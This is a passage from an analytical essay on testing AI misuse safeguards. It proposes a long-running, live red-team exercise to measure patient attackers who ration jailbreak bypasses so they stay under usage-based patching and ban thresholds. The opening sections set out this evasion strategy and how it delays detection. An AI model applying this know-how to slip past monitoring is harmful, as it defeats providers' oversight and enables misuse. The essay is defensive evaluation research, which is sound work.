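| 2 a day | Last 30 days | Never | 97% | 710 |

When the provider counts all past use, quiet use keeps a bypass alive longer but yields far fewer answers. When the provider counts only the last 30 days, the quiet attacker never exceeds 60 answers in that period, so the provider never patches the bypass. Heavy use still yields more in total, because new bypasses are easy to find. If each search took 100 days, heavy use would yield 300 answers in the first year, while quiet use would yield 530 if the provider counted only the last 30 days. Stronger safeguards can therefore make quiet use more attractive, unless the provider also counts use over a long period.

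Outsiders cannot easily tell whether quiet use is happening. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found only publicly available information in the examples Fable 5 had produced, and no sign in recent usage that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. This is reassuring about obvious misuse, but such a review can find only what the reviewers or their tools recognise as harmful.

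Quiet use also affects which bypasses a provider hears about and repairs first. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks and invites researchers to submit any they find in Fable 5. The scale adds up how much a technique helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability. That score makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since few people will find the technique soon, but it is a poor guide to what a patient group could do, because such a group can put in those months of work. Reviewers can raise a rating if they think the formula underestimates the danger.

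### A test that would measure patience

Clymer and colleagues evaluate bans separately because frequent bans would leave testers less time to look for bypasses and make the results more erratic. But separate tests can't capture how the safeguards interact, which requires a test that runs them all together. For example, the attacker learns something from a refusal, but the refusal also adds to the evidence against the account. Using a bypass less often delays both the ban and the patch.

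The same testers would have to spend at least six months working toward a goal that takes many steps. They would start with ordinary accounts and, unlike the testers in the two-month exercise, learn only what a customer could. Enforcement would be live, and the staff who review accounts wouldn't know which ones belonged to the test.

Testers would pay for each new account from a fixed budget, at a price based on what resellers charge and how long identity checks take. The provider would keep patching and adjusting its safeguards as usual, including changes that make them more permissive. It could delay bans for a few teams to test whether hiding feedback slows an AI attacker as it slowed the Instagram services.

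The main result would be the total harm each team did across all its accounts before the provider detected it. The measure of harm should reflect the quality of the answers as well as their number, because bypasses can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two bypasses reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The provider should also record how soon each team returned after a ban and how many honest customers the provider's defences disrupted in the meantime.

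Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers a wage plus a bonus for successful evasion, giving them no shares in the company, and dismissing those who do much worse than the rest. In a six-month test, the dismissal rule could remove patient testers, who may have no results until near the end. It would suit them better to be paid at the end of the test for progress that went undetected.

### What such a test would cost

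Twelve teams of two people working for six months would supply 12 person-years of labour. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, they would cost $3 million, not counting the provider's own staff. This is far more than a $35,000 bounty, but a company that trains frontier models could afford it.

Precision is a bigger problem. If the standard deviation of harm before detection is about equal to the mean, we could estimate the mean only to within about 57% from 12 completed campaigns. If each team completed five campaigns, starting again whenever it was caught, the total of 60 would narrow this to 25%. The most patient teams would complete the fewest campaigns, so the analysis would have to include campaigns that were still undetected when the test ended.

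Running the test on a live service would put real users at risk. A monitor that links accounts by content might connect a customer to a test team, then refuse the customer's requests or ban them. Patches trained on the testers' prompts could block similar legitimate work, and reviewers would spend time on invented cases while real ones waited. A small group with a list of the test accounts could check every ban based on a link to one of them before it took effect, and remove the testers' evidence from the monitor afterwards. The check would slow enforcement slightly, but that seems justified to avoid closing an innocent person's account.

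The testers' goals also have to be harmless if achieved. A provider could tell its classifiers to treat an invented substance as forbidden. This wouldn't affect real customers, but only the testers would ask about the substance, so they would be unrealistically easy to find. Forbidding a real but harmless subject would hide the testers among customers who ask about it, but the classifiers would also refuse some of those customers' legitimate questions.

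A sealed copy of the service with simulated customers avoids most of these dangers and seems the better place to begin. But simulated customers are probably more uniform than real ones, so misuse would stand out more. A provider could use the copy to find the worst failures, then run a smaller live test to check its estimate of harm. It could publish the harm done, the time taken and the number of accounts used without revealing which signals led to the bans. An outside evaluator should decide when the test ends, because the provider would have a reason to stop it before the most patient teams succeeded.
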